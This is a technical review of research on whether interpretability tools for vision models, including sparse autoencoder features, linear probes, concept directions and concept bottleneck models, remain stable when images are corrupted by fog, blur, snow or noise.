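A sparse feature can switch off completely even when the underlying activation barely changes. For example, a top-k SAE might keep two features per patch. On a clean patch of lawn, the encoder gives three features scores of 3.0, 2.1 and 2.0, and after some noise the scores are 2.9, 1.9 and 2.05. No score changes by more than 0.2, and the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.999. But the SAE sets everything outside the top two to zero, so the clean code is (3.0, 2.1, 0) and the noisy code is (2.9, 0, 2.05). The cosine similarity between the codes is 0.67, and their Jaccard overlap is one third. If the second feature had been labelled "grass", someone reading the noisy code could conclude that the patch no longer showed grass.

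How easily this happens depends on the gap between the last score the SAE keeps and the first one it rejects. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, call this gap the top-k margin:

$$m = a_{(k)} - a_{(k+1)}$$

Here $a_{(j)}$ is the $j$th largest score. The active set cannot change if every score moves by less than $m/2$. In the example the margin is 0.1, but the second feature's score fell by 0.2 and the third's rose by 0.05.

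Huang and colleagues measured this kind of switching in the language model GPT-2, using paraphrases as the disturbance. They grouped active features by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the farthest group. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction, but a rarely active feature's chance of surviving a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. A larger $k$ puts the cutoff where the scores are more crowded, and the share of inputs with a margin under 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%.

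This complicates the choice of $k$ for a fog study. A larger $k$ makes the Jaccard overlap less sensitive to individual feature changes, but if images behave like text in GPT-2, it also makes the rare features less reliable, and those are often the specific ones that people want to name. The GPT-2 percentages shouldn't be applied to images, though, because adding noise to a photograph differs from rewording a sentence. It may also be correct for some rare features to disappear. Huang and colleagues point out that a feature for a particular wording should disappear when the wording changes. Likewise, a feature for fine texture should disappear under blur.

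Features switch off differently in other kinds of SAE. In a plain ReLU SAE, each feature fades to zero as its own score falls, regardless of the other features' scores. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across each training batch, then uses an estimated threshold after training. A feature near that threshold can still switch off abruptly, but only because its own score fell. The number of active features can change in both variants, so it helps to count gains and losses separately, as *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for language models. If $A$ and $A'$ are the sets of active features before and after the change, $|A'\setminus A|/|A'|$ is the fraction of features active afterwards that are newly active, and $|A\setminus A'|/|A|$ is the fraction of originally active features that have become inactive.

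### One quality spread over many features

Sometimes one feature should turn off as another turns on. For example, brightness varies continuously, and an SAE may divide its range among several features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such qualities, which trace out a curve or surface (a manifold) in activation space. An SAE could represent the whole curve with a small fixed group of features whose strengths vary along it, which they call capture. Or its features could tile the curve, each responding to one stretch. They call this shattering if the sets of active features hardly overlap along the curve, and dilution if many redundant features overlap.

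Bhalla and colleagues looked for these patterns in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When they varied the year mentioned in a text, the activations of individual features rose and fell smoothly over limited ranges, and some features became active again every ten years, at years with the same final digit. Across five types of SAE, reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so Bhalla and colleagues place current SAEs in the dilution regime rather than compact capture.

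They did not test images, so the idea that vision SAEs tile brightness is a conjecture, though a plausible one, since some of DINO's concepts capture illumination across a scene. Suppose an SAE has one feature for bright scenes, one for moderate light and one for dim scenes. Between noon and dusk the active feature changes from the first to the last, and the Jaccard overlap among the three is zero, even though the SAE has represented the light correctly throughout. This becomes a problem if a feature mixes lighting with content. A feature that people named "grass" after looking at sunny lawns might respond only to sunlit grass, with a separate feature for grass in shade. In that case, poor light would reveal that the name was too broad from the start.

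One could check for tiling by darkening photographs in small steps and plotting each feature's activity against brightness. Smooth curves that peak at about the same brightness in many photographs would suggest tiling, whereas switching near a cutoff should look more erratic. Measuring the stability of the group instead of its members would also make sense. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shape of a curve best by projecting activations onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions. Similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide to which features belong together. Statistics on which features tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better.

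There is firmer evidence that vision SAEs break up objects and regions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 often split one visual concept, such as grass, across several features. A feature's map can have holes inside the object it should cover, and neighbouring patches of the same region can activate different features. The researchers attribute this partly to the training loss, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss, so training does not encourage the same feature to activate on two adjacent patches of grass.

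Mencattini and colleagues did not test corruptions. But if different patches of a lawn already activate different features in a clean image, a little noise may well switch some patches from one of these features to another. Comparing codes patch by patch would then show heavy drift, even if the same few features were still active across the lawn as a whole. A fog study could guard against this by also comparing the features active anywhere in the region.

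### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment by Gao and colleagues on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The "adversarial fine-tuning" in their paper's title means further training on ordinary corrupted images, not adversarial ones.

They applied three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the six sets. They then tested the copies on 1,000 new images. On blurred images, the original model had an accuracy of 0.649, while the copies trained on blur levels 1, 2 and 4 reached 0.725, 0.744 and 0.753. Training on blur made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy images, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean images also barely changed.

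To see what had changed inside the model, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of its second-to-last transformer layer. They tried a ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE with $k=32$, each with 32 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. The cosine similarity between clean and blurred patches, described earlier, closely matched between models for both types of SAE. The fine-tuned model in that comparison was the copy trained on the strongest blur.

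The fine-tuned model was ten percentage points more accurate than the original, but its features were about as sensitive to blur. This comparison doesn't show whether the features survived blur, because Gao and colleagues give no average similarity, and the result would have been the same whether the typical cosine similarity was 0.9 or 0.4.

Part of the accuracy gain may have arisen after the SAE, in the last transformer layer and the classifier. It can't all have arisen there, because another test found changes in earlier layers. In that test, the model's final classifier was applied at each layer to the vector that summarises the whole image. On blurred images, the fine-tuned copies reached the correct class at an earlier layer than the original did, and their probability for it rose above the original's in the middle to late layers. One possible explanation is that the classifier uses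 only the summary vector, while the similarities compare patches. A change in how the model combines its patches could then improve the label without making the patches' own codes any more stable. Another is that only a few features matter for the label, and the cosine hides changes in them by averaging over many that don't.

A model can apparently become robust without replacing its features. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalises adding or removing SAE features during fine-tuning, and it matches or exceeds the best earlier results on ImageNet shift benchmarks. These results don't establish whether the features keep their meaning in a blurred image.

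The experiment is also limited to one model and one layer, and it doesn't test weather or lighting corruptions. Gao and colleagues trained the SAEs on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, which suited their purpose because it can help the dictionary represent blurred activations properly. But most people who use SAEs train them on ordinary photographs, and those SAEs may do worse in fog. A dictionary trained on blurred images can also learn features for blur itself. These should activate on the corrupted image, which would lower the cosine similarity even if the other features didn't change.

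### Removing the corruption from the representation

If a corruption simply added a "noise" component to every activation, one could subtract it and recover the clean features. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, ran an experiment that bears on this. Their benchmark tests steering, which means changing a model's representation directly in order to change its prediction. They took the final representations of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP for images from ten ImageNet classes and trained a small classifier on top. Using 500 pairs of clean and corrupted images, they fitted a unit vector $v$ for the corruption and removed that direction from each representation $h$:

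$$\bar h = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

They score the result by the share of the lost accuracy that is still missing afterwards:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted, steered}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This steering disparity is 0 if steering restores all of the accuracy, 1 if it restores none, and above 1 if it makes matters worse. The simplest way to find $v$ is to subtract the average clean representation from the average corrupted one. One can do this on the representations themselves, or on their SAE codes and then decode the difference. At severity 4, the scores were:

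| Model | Shot noise, direct | Shot noise, via SAE | Glass blur, direct | Glass blur, via SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| DINOv2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| SigLIP | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

All of these directions detected the corruption almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.95. But removing them recovered at most 18% of the lost accuracy, and under glass blur it often reduced accuracy further. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that principal component analysis, which uses the direction of greatest variation, was the best method on ImageNet-C. Its best score was still only 0.70, and it scored 2.3 on DINOv2 with shot noise.

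These numbers rule out the simplest account of corruption. Suppose noise added the same vector $d$ to every representation. The average difference would then be $d$, so $v$ would point along it, and

$$(h+d) - \big(v\cdot(h+d)\big)v = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

If each corruption shifted every image in the same direction, removing that direction would leave a corrupted image exactly where its clean original ends up after the same treatment. Removing these directions from clean images did not reduce accuracy, so the disparity should have been 0, but it was much larger. Shot noise and glass blur must therefore move different images in different ways, destroy information, or both. The method can work, as it did when Zaigrajew and colleagues overlaid the word "husky" on photographs of cats and removing the average difference reduced SigLIP's disparity to 0.11.

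This means that finding a sparse feature that reliably indicates noise does not guarantee that the noise can be undone. It also makes it less likely that applying the same correction to every image would restore the clean code. The evidence covers only ten classes and two corruptions, and it concerns a single vector for the whole image. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so a more elaborate correction might do better.

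### Has the model failed, or only the dictionary?

When a grass feature stops activating on a foggy lawn, the model may no longer represent the grass, or the SAE may fail to detect a representation that is still there. The benchmark contains some evidence on both possibilities. The classifier used the models' representations directly, so a poor dictionary cannot explain its lost accuracy. But the SAEs also reconstructed the representations of corrupted images less accurately. Zaigrajew and colleagues had trained these top-k SAEs, with $k=64$, on a large set of captioned web images. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 16% on clean images to 24% on corrupted ones for DINOv2, from 8% to 13% for CLIP and from 7% to 9% for SigLIP.

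The same table gives identical figures for CLIP and SigLIP on images with a text watermark. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the DINOv2 result, which suggests a real but partial loss, is safer to rely on. The DINOv2 dictionary left about 30% of the variance unexplained on photographs of skin lesions, an unfamiliar subject, which is more than it left on familiar subjects with added noise.

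*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, a 2026 study, separates the two kinds of failure more deliberately. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small additions to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. People often train an SAE on the original CLIP and keep using it after such fine-tuning. The study compares three arrangements: the original CLIP with a generic SAE, the adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with a new SAE trained on its activations in the new domain.

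The generic SAE became less reliable as the new domain grew less like ImageNet. The decline appeared in reconstruction error, the number of active features, class selectivity, and the accuracy CLIP retained when using the SAE's reconstructions. Training a new SAE on the same adapted model recovered much of the loss, so that part of the loss came from the generic SAE's dictionary. The study also found that the usual interpretability test, which uses only the images that activate a feature most strongly, can make features seem more interpretable than they are after a shift. A feature may have coherent top images and still fire weakly on almost everything.

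None of this involved fog or noise, and the fine-tuning changed the model as well as the images. Still, it gives a good reason not to attribute every feature failure to the vision model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from SAEs trained on DINOv2 and ImageNet performed competitively on out-of-distribution images, which is some evidence that a dictionary can stay useful under a shift. That result measures thousands of features together. A classifier that uses all of them can still work when many fail, but someone who relies on a single feature, such as one called "grass", has no other features to fall back on if it fails.

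A fog study could locate the fault by first checking that feature's score in the SAE before the cutoff. If the score has hardly changed, the top-k rule dropped the feature because other features now outscore it. If the score has fallen, a second probe, fitted to foggy activations, can show whether the model still represents the grass.

If the probe succeeds, the problem lies in the SAE's encoder or decoder. The encoder quickly estimates the best sparse code, and Mencattini and colleagues note that this estimate can be worse than a code found by solving for it directly. One can therefore keep the decoder fixed and search for the code that minimizes the sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty for the foggy activation. If the grass feature becomes active again, its direction still fits and the encoder failed to detect it. If it stays at zero, the direction may no longer fit. The remaining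 option is then to train a new SAE on foggy images, and another on clean images as a baseline for how much SAEs differ between random seeds.

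## Do concept directions, probes and concept bottlenecks survive corruption?

A concept direction gives each image a single score, which other features can't set to zero as they can in a top-k SAE. The score can still fail in fog, either because the threshold is now wrong or because the evidence for the concept is gone. A user can easily fix the first problem by moving the threshold, but the second has no easy fix.

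### A misplaced threshold or missing evidence

In a toy model with only two units, every photograph can be plotted as a point on a graph. Photographs with grass form a round cloud centred on (3, 1), and an equal number without grass form another centred on (1, 1). Each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. A probe that uses only the horizontal coordinate and predicts "grass" when it is above 2 is right 98% of the time.

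If fog moves every point 1.5 units to the left, the clouds stay the same distance apart, but the grass cloud now centres on 1.5, below the threshold. The probe then detects grass in only 16% of the photographs that contain it, although it still rejects nearly all the others, so its accuracy falls to 58%. Moving the threshold to 0.5 restores its accuracy to 98%.

Now suppose that fog instead moves the centres of the two clouds closer together, to 2.1 and 1.9, without changing their widths, so the clouds overlap almost completely. Accuracy is again 58%, but this time no other threshold would do better.

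Recalibration means adjusting the threshold or scale of a score while keeping its direction. It fixes the shifted clouds and does nothing for the merged ones. A common form subtracts the average activation $m$ of the images at hand before applying the probe's weights $w$:

$$s(x) = w\cdot(f(x)-m)$$

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses this kind of centring when it moves probes between two styles of drawn image. The method assumes that the concept is about as common in the new images as in the old ones. If all the foggy photographs show a car park, subtracting their average puts about half of them on the "grass" side.

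Real activations have many more dimensions, so fog can also leave the clouds well separated along a different axis. The old direction then fails at every threshold, but a newly trained probe works.

### How clean-trained probes do on corrupted images

Developers of image encoders often train a linear classifier on clean photographs and run it unchanged on corrupted ones. *DINOv3* (2025) compares encoders this way, and its own model, the successor to DINOv2, was the most robust to ImageNet-C's corruptions. These classifiers predict object classes, not concepts such as grass, and a ranking of encoders doesn't show which kind of failure causes the remaining errors.

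How well a probe withstands corruption depends on where in the network it is applied. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clean CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested them under contrast changes, Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and speckle noise. As severity rose, the best alternative had a growing advantage over the usual choice, the last layer's output, and the best depth moved earlier in the network. So at least some of the information that can't be recovered from a corrupted image with a last-layer probe is still available to a linear probe elsewhere.

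Odonnat and colleagues chose the best place using the test results, so the gain is an upper limit on what a user could achieve. The gain also varies between encoders. In their comparison across datasets, the gain under speckle noise was 4.4 percentage points for AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict successive parts of its input, but only 0.5 points for DINOv3.

With CLIP, a concept direction doesn't have to be fitted. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector, and the score is that vector's cosine similarity with the image's vector. Corrupting the image doesn't change the text vector, but *BATCLIP* (2024) found that even severity 1 noticeably lowered CLIP's accuracy for most corruptions. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, mean accuracy was as low as 24.5%.

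Chandhok and Tandon (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?*, ran a small student project that includes weather. For the transformer version of CLIP, accuracy was 93.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 94.2% on clean images from PASCAL VOC, which are much larger. Under corruption it fell as follows:

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, severity 2 | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | PASCAL VOC, severity 2 | PASCAL VOC, severity 5 |
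|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 76.0 | 27.1 | 92.7 | 82.5 |
| Snow | 71.6 | 53.1 | 81.0 | 72.6 |
| Motion blur | 43.0 | 19.2 | 88.3 | 57.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 34.1 | 14.2 | 87.6 | 36.3 |

The heaviest fog caused a drop of 67 points on the tiny images and 12 on the larger ones. The two datasets also differ in their classes, but I expect image size explains a good part of the gap, since a 32-pixel photograph has little detail to begin with. Many corruption studies use CIFAR images, so their results may exaggerate how much corruption affects ordinary photographs.

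Chandhok and Tandon also plotted CLIP's image vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two. The classes form ten clusters on clean CIFAR-10 images, but under the heaviest snow they saw only random points. The model still labelled 53% of those snowy images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so much of the class information had survived even though the plot didn't show it.

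*Mint* (2025) measures CLIP's image vectors more systematically, using two variances: the spread of images around their class average, and the spread of the class averages themselves. Both fell steadily as severity rose, for all 15 corruption types. Across 76 settings of CIFAR-100-C, the variance between classes tracked accuracy very closely.

This "variance collapse" looks like the merging clouds, but it need not be. Suppose corruption shrinks every vector $h$ towards a common centre $m$ by a factor $s$. The score for class $k$, with direction $w_k$, becomes

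$$w_k\cdot h' = w_k\cdot m + s\,w_k\cdot(h-m)$$

As $s$ gets smaller, the first term dominates. It is the same for every image, so the model increasingly tends to give them all the same label. But each class's cluster of features has shrunk along with the distances between clusters, and subtracting $m$ would restore the original ranking of the classes. Evidence about the class is lost only if the variance between classes falls faster than the variance within them. The correlation with accuracy can't show whether this happens, partly because stronger corruption lowers both quantities.

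In steering experiments by Zaigrajew and colleagues, removing the average effect of the corruption recovered little of the lost accuracy, which is evidence against a simple shift, at least for noise. They left severity 5 out of their evaluation because the damage often hides the object, and when it does, a better probe or encoder cannot be expected to help.

### Directions that pick out the corruption

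A linear direction can also represent a model's mistakes. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) fitted one such direction for each class. They computed CLIP vectors for held-out images of the class, then trained a support vector machine (SVM) to separate the images the model had labelled correctly from the rest. An SVM is a linear classifier that keeps the widest possible margin between two groups. The vector perpendicular to its boundary is the "failure direction" for that class.

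In one test, Jain and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 10% of ImageNet's training images and to half of the validation and test images. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 48.9% accuracy on the whole test set and 43.0% on the noisy half. They then ranked the test images of each class by how strongly the SVM predicted a mistake. The top of this ranking contained a larger share of noisy images than the top of a ranking by the model's own lack of confidence. The SVM picked up the noise without labels for it, because many of the model's mistakes were on noisy images.

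However, the direction captures more than noise, since some of the "hardest" photographs of tench, a kind of fish, were clean but showed the fish in a strange position. The SVM also learned from validation images, half of which were noisy, so one could not expect it to find fog without foggy images in the validation set.

Later researchers had better results when they fitted directions to the corruption itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues found directions that separate clean from corrupted images almost perfectly. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that visual features also encode how a camera took and processed an image.

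*Uniformity First* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that naming the corruption in the text prompts, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog", doesn't restore CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C, even with ten synonyms for each corruption. It concludes that CLIP does not adequately represent concepts of image quality. I don't think the experiment supports so strong a conclusion. Adding the same words to every class's prompt probably moves all the text vectors in a similar way, which raises or lowers all the class scores together and leaves the top-scoring class unchanged. The prompts could therefore fail even if the image vectors encode fog well.

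### Concept bottlenecks in snow and fog

An early comparison found little sign that corruption does more damage in a CBM, even though the label there depends on the concept scores alone. Sheth and Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, applied seven corruptions (Gaussian noise, blur, zoom blur, snow, fog, brightness and contrast) to photographs of 200 bird species, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and microscope slides of 13 types of tumour.

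Their own model, coop-CBM, adds two things to the training of a CBM. The network that predicts concepts must also guess the label directly, through an extra output that plays no part in the final prediction. A second penalty, the concept orthogonal loss, pulls together the internal vectors of images that share a concept and pushes those of images that differ towards right angles. Accuracy on the birds was:

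| Model | Clean | Snow | Fog | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 82.3 | 60.1 | 74.1 | 65.2 | 53.4 | 63.3 |
| Jointly trained CBM | 80.1 | 60.6 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1 | 61.5 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 53.3 | 64.9 |

The ordinary CBM was about two points behind the standard classifier on clean bird images and level with it on corrupted ones. Coop-CBM was the most accurate overall, but its lead over the standard classifier was similar on clean bird images (1.8 points) and corrupted ones (1.6 points), so here it seems to be more accurate but not more robust. On the animal images, its lead grew from 0.8 points on clean images to 2.2 on corrupted ones. On the tumour slides, it shrank from 3.1 points to 2.5.

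These figures are all for label predictions. Sheth and Kahou report how accurately the models predict concepts on clean images, but not on corrupted ones. Label accuracy can differ from concept accuracy because of leakage, which means that a CBM's concept scores carry extra information about the label. For example, the score for "blue wing" might be slightly higher for one species than for another with equally blue wings. A leaky model can therefore identify the right species in fog even when its concept scores are wrong.

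### The hyperbolic concept bottleneck

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, May 2026) compared concept scores under corruption in its own model, HypCBM, and a standard label-free concept bottleneck model (CBM). A label-free CBM doesn't need images annotated with concepts. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, a text encoder turns each attribute into a direction, and the concept score is the cosine similarity between that direction and the image's vector. The list for CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, had 613 concepts.

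HypCBM replaces each direction with a cone in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, since each level of a branching tree has many more members than the one above. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre and have wide cones. Specific ones such as "dog" lie farther out and have narrow cones, ideally inside those of their parents. The activation of concept $i$ is

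$$a_i = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, $\omega_i$ is the angle from the axis to the cone's edge, and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. With $\eta$ at 1.4, the value for CIFAR-100, a concept is active if the image lies inside its cone or a little way outside.

Uyterlinde and colleagues ran HypCBM and the baseline on CIFAR-100-C and measured the Jaccard overlap between the concepts active on each clean image and on its corrupted version. They set the baseline's threshold so that both models had the same number of active concepts on average. At severity 1, the baseline's overlap fell as low as 0.3 under noise. HypCBM's overlap was about 0.3 higher on average across the corruption categories, and its labels were more accurate for 13 of the 15 corruptions. At severity 5, HypCBM's average overlap was above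 0.7, and the gap between the models was about 0.35.

That is a big difference, but it may not come from the cones. The paper doesn't name the baseline's encoder for this test. In its test of whether concepts respect their hierarchy, the baseline uses CLIP, while HypCBM uses HyCoCLIP, which was trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs as CLIP but with a different objective. A linear probe on HyCoCLIP scores 76.3% on clean CIFAR-100 images, against 73.1% for CLIP, so some or all of HypCBM's advantage in accuracy under corruption could come from the encoder. Uyterlinde and colleagues compared cones and cosines on the same encoder, and the cones did much better, but that comparison covered clean accuracy and hierarchy, not corruption.

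I worry more that broad concepts may be stable because they are uninformative. A concept like "object" stays active in any weather, but it is also active on any picture. Uyterlinde and colleagues removed roughly the most generic fifth of concepts from both models' lists, because concepts near the centre have cones so wide that they activate indiscriminately. The concepts just past that cutoff are still very broad. By the paper's formula, their cones extend about 70 degrees from the axis, compared with 30 degrees for a concept nearly twice as far from the centre. If noise turns an image's vector by 10 degrees away from both axes, $\phi/\omega$ rises by 0.14 for the broad concept and 0.33 for the narrow one.

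Matching the number of active concepts doesn't remove this problem. If a model activates 20 concepts per image, and 15 of them are the same for nearly every image, two unrelated photographs that share only those 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. An overlap of 0.7 between a clean photograph and its noisy version is then only slightly higher than the overlap between unrelated photographs. Uyterlinde and colleagues don't report the overlap between unrelated clean images, which would show how much of HypCBM's stability comes from concepts that are active for nearly every image. Some of HypCBM's concepts must be informative, since it reaches 44.3% accuracy on 100 classes with a budget of five concepts, but the concepts that decide the label may not be the ones that keep the overlap high.

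The baseline's low score may also be due to its fixed cutoff. If noise lowers all the baseline's cosine similarities a little, many concepts drop below the cutoff even though their order hasn't changed. This is the shifted-cloud problem again, and recalibration might raise the baseline's overlap considerably. An easy test would be to keep the same number of top-scoring concepts for each corrupted image as for its clean original.

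### Stable concept scores with unstable labels

In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues appear to find that labels change while the concept scores stay the same. They compared a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a CBM built on the same network. Their images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture, with a layer of named concepts in between. They either added noise to the latent code, which changes the picture smoothly, or flipped some of the concepts before the generator drew the picture, rather than applying fog or blur.

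They then counted how often the predicted label changed. For birds, the CBM's label changed more often at every strength they tried:

| Change to the generated bird | Standard classifier, labels changed (%) | CBM, labels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| 1 of 15 concepts flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 |
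| 5 of 15 concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| 10 of 15 concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The differences are small, and only the one for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, each model's labels changed only about 6% of the time, even with ten concepts flipped. Zhang and colleagues found that labels are less stable when classes resemble one another, which fits the contrast between the results for 200 bird species and those for RIVAL-10.

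The paper describes the CBM's concept scores as comparatively stable because they moved only a limited distance even when ten concepts had flipped. This is an odd measure of stability, because if the generator really has changed ten of a bird's attributes, the concept scores should change a lot, and perhaps the label should too. Fog, by contrast, leaves the bird's attributes unchanged. The scores also moved under latent noise. From the weakest noise to the strongest, the average distance they moved rose from 1.28 to 4.84, while the share of changed labels rose from 31% to 93%. This distance tracked label changes better than the number of flipped concepts did.

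For natural corruptions, I would conclude from this experiment only that a concept bottleneck doesn't make predictions robust by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether concept scores remain reliable in bad weather.

### The missing test under weather

None of these researchers directly tested concept directions under weather corruption, which would mean fitting a direction for a named concept such as grass on clear photographs and then checking it against labelled photographs in fog or snow. The CLIP experiments with weather use the names of whole objects. HypCBM was tested under weather corruption, but only for whether the active concepts stayed the same, not whether they were correct. Zaigrajew and colleagues focused on corruptions that lowered accuracy consistently across models, which fog and snow did not.

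The bird photographs used by Sheth and Kahou would be a good place to start, since they are labelled for attributes such as wing colour and beak colour. One could train a probe for each attribute on the clean photographs and test it on the snowy and foggy versions. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure because most attributes are absent from any given bird. A probe that always predicted "absent" would score well, so accuracy would hardly show the damage if fog pushed every score below the threshold. A better measure would be how often a bird with the attribute scores higher than one without it. One could then test how much of the lost performance recalibration and retraining each recover.

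The corrupted images would also need new visibility ratings. Annotators rated how visible each attribute was, on a scale from 1 to 4, in clean photographs. Without new ratings, a probe would be marked wrong for missing a wing that the snow had covered.

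## Which features drift, and are they the ones that cause errors?

The features that change most in fog may not be the ones that cause the model to mislabel an image. A haze feature should rise sharply in fog, but the rest of the model may not use it. A much smaller change in a fur feature might be enough to change the label from "dog" to "sheep". To find out which changes cause errors, researchers have to switch features off, or restore their values from the clean image, and see how the output changes.

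### Stable and unstable channels in a ResNet

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked for the parts of an image classifier that stay steady under natural corruptions. They tested its channels, the units that each produce a map of responses. If $z$ is a channel's map for a clean image $x$, and $z'$ is its map for the corrupted image $x'$, they call the feature robust when

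$$\frac{\lVert z'-z\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert} < \gamma$$

This is close to the ratio of feature change to input change in the foggy lawn example. The threshold $\gamma$ sets how strict the test is. They average the ratio over many images to judge a whole channel.

They applied this test to a pretrained ResNet-18 under Gaussian noise and fog. A large share of the features near the input was robust. The share shrank with depth, and at strict thresholds few robust features remained in the deepest layers. The other corruption types they plotted gave the same pattern. Small increases across many layers can produce this pattern. If each of eight layers makes the change caused by the corruption 10% larger, the change more than doubles by the end.

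However, the size of the trend depends on how one scales the two norms. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the channel's drift ten times larger. Dividing the drift by the size of the clean map removes this problem, but then a channel that is nearly inactive on the clean image will look unstable after even a tiny change. Deep channels often respond only to specific things, so many of them are inactive on any given photograph.

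The definition also doesn't account for whether a feature is useful. A channel that gives the same output for every image is perfectly robust but carries no information about the image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out predictions, and they ran a separate experiment to connect robustness to them. They ranked the channels in the network's first stage by their average ratio for a given corruption and split them into a stable half and an unstable half. They set one half to zero and trained a new linear classifier on the resulting features from clean images. Then they measured the robustness gap, defined as accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones.

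The gap was smaller with the stable half for all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, both for the whole model and for classifiers attached at intermediate depths. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model's robustness depends on how common robust features are.

That is decent evidence that unstable early channels pass damage on to the rest of the network. But a small gap between clean and corrupted accuracy can also mean that there was little accuracy to lose. Suppose the stable channels gave 50% on clean images and 35% on corrupted ones, while the unstable channels gave 62% and 40%. The stable half would have the smaller gap, but the unstable half would be more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. The two accuracies would be more informative than the difference between them. It is also hard to learn much about named concepts from this experiment, since channels this close to the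 input typically respond to edges and colours, and the researchers didn't label them. The stable half may also contain different channels in fog than in noise.

One training method keeps the most stable first-stage channels and replaces the others with altered copies of the stable ones. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7% but lowered its accuracy on uncorrupted images from 75.7% to 74.5%.

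### Why late features can drift more and reveal less

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found that corrupted images were easier to tell from clean ones in layers 4 and 7 of a vision transformer than in its last layer. One might expect the opposite if deep features drift the most.

Both results can be true, because drift is measured against the clean version of the same image, while detection relies on a comparison with clean images in general. Suppose an early feature varies little between clean photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fog raises it by 0.2 on every photograph. If the values follow a bell curve, a foggy photograph scores higher than a random clean one 92% of the time. Now suppose a late feature has a standard deviation of 3, and fog raises it by 2 on half of the photographs and lowers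 it by 2 on the rest. This feature drifts ten times as far as the early one, but a foggy photograph scores higher than a random clean one only half the time.

This kind of late drift is also more dangerous. When the features of a corrupted dog image move to where a cat's features normally lie, the model predicts "cat" and nothing in its last layer looks unusual. The score that Karmacharya and colleagues use makes this even harder to notice, because it compares each image with the average for the class the model predicts, so the corrupted dog is compared with the average cat.

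One of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the two findings may be compatible. They distinguish corrupted images from clean ones by the overall size of the first layer's output, even though early features are the most stable by their measure.

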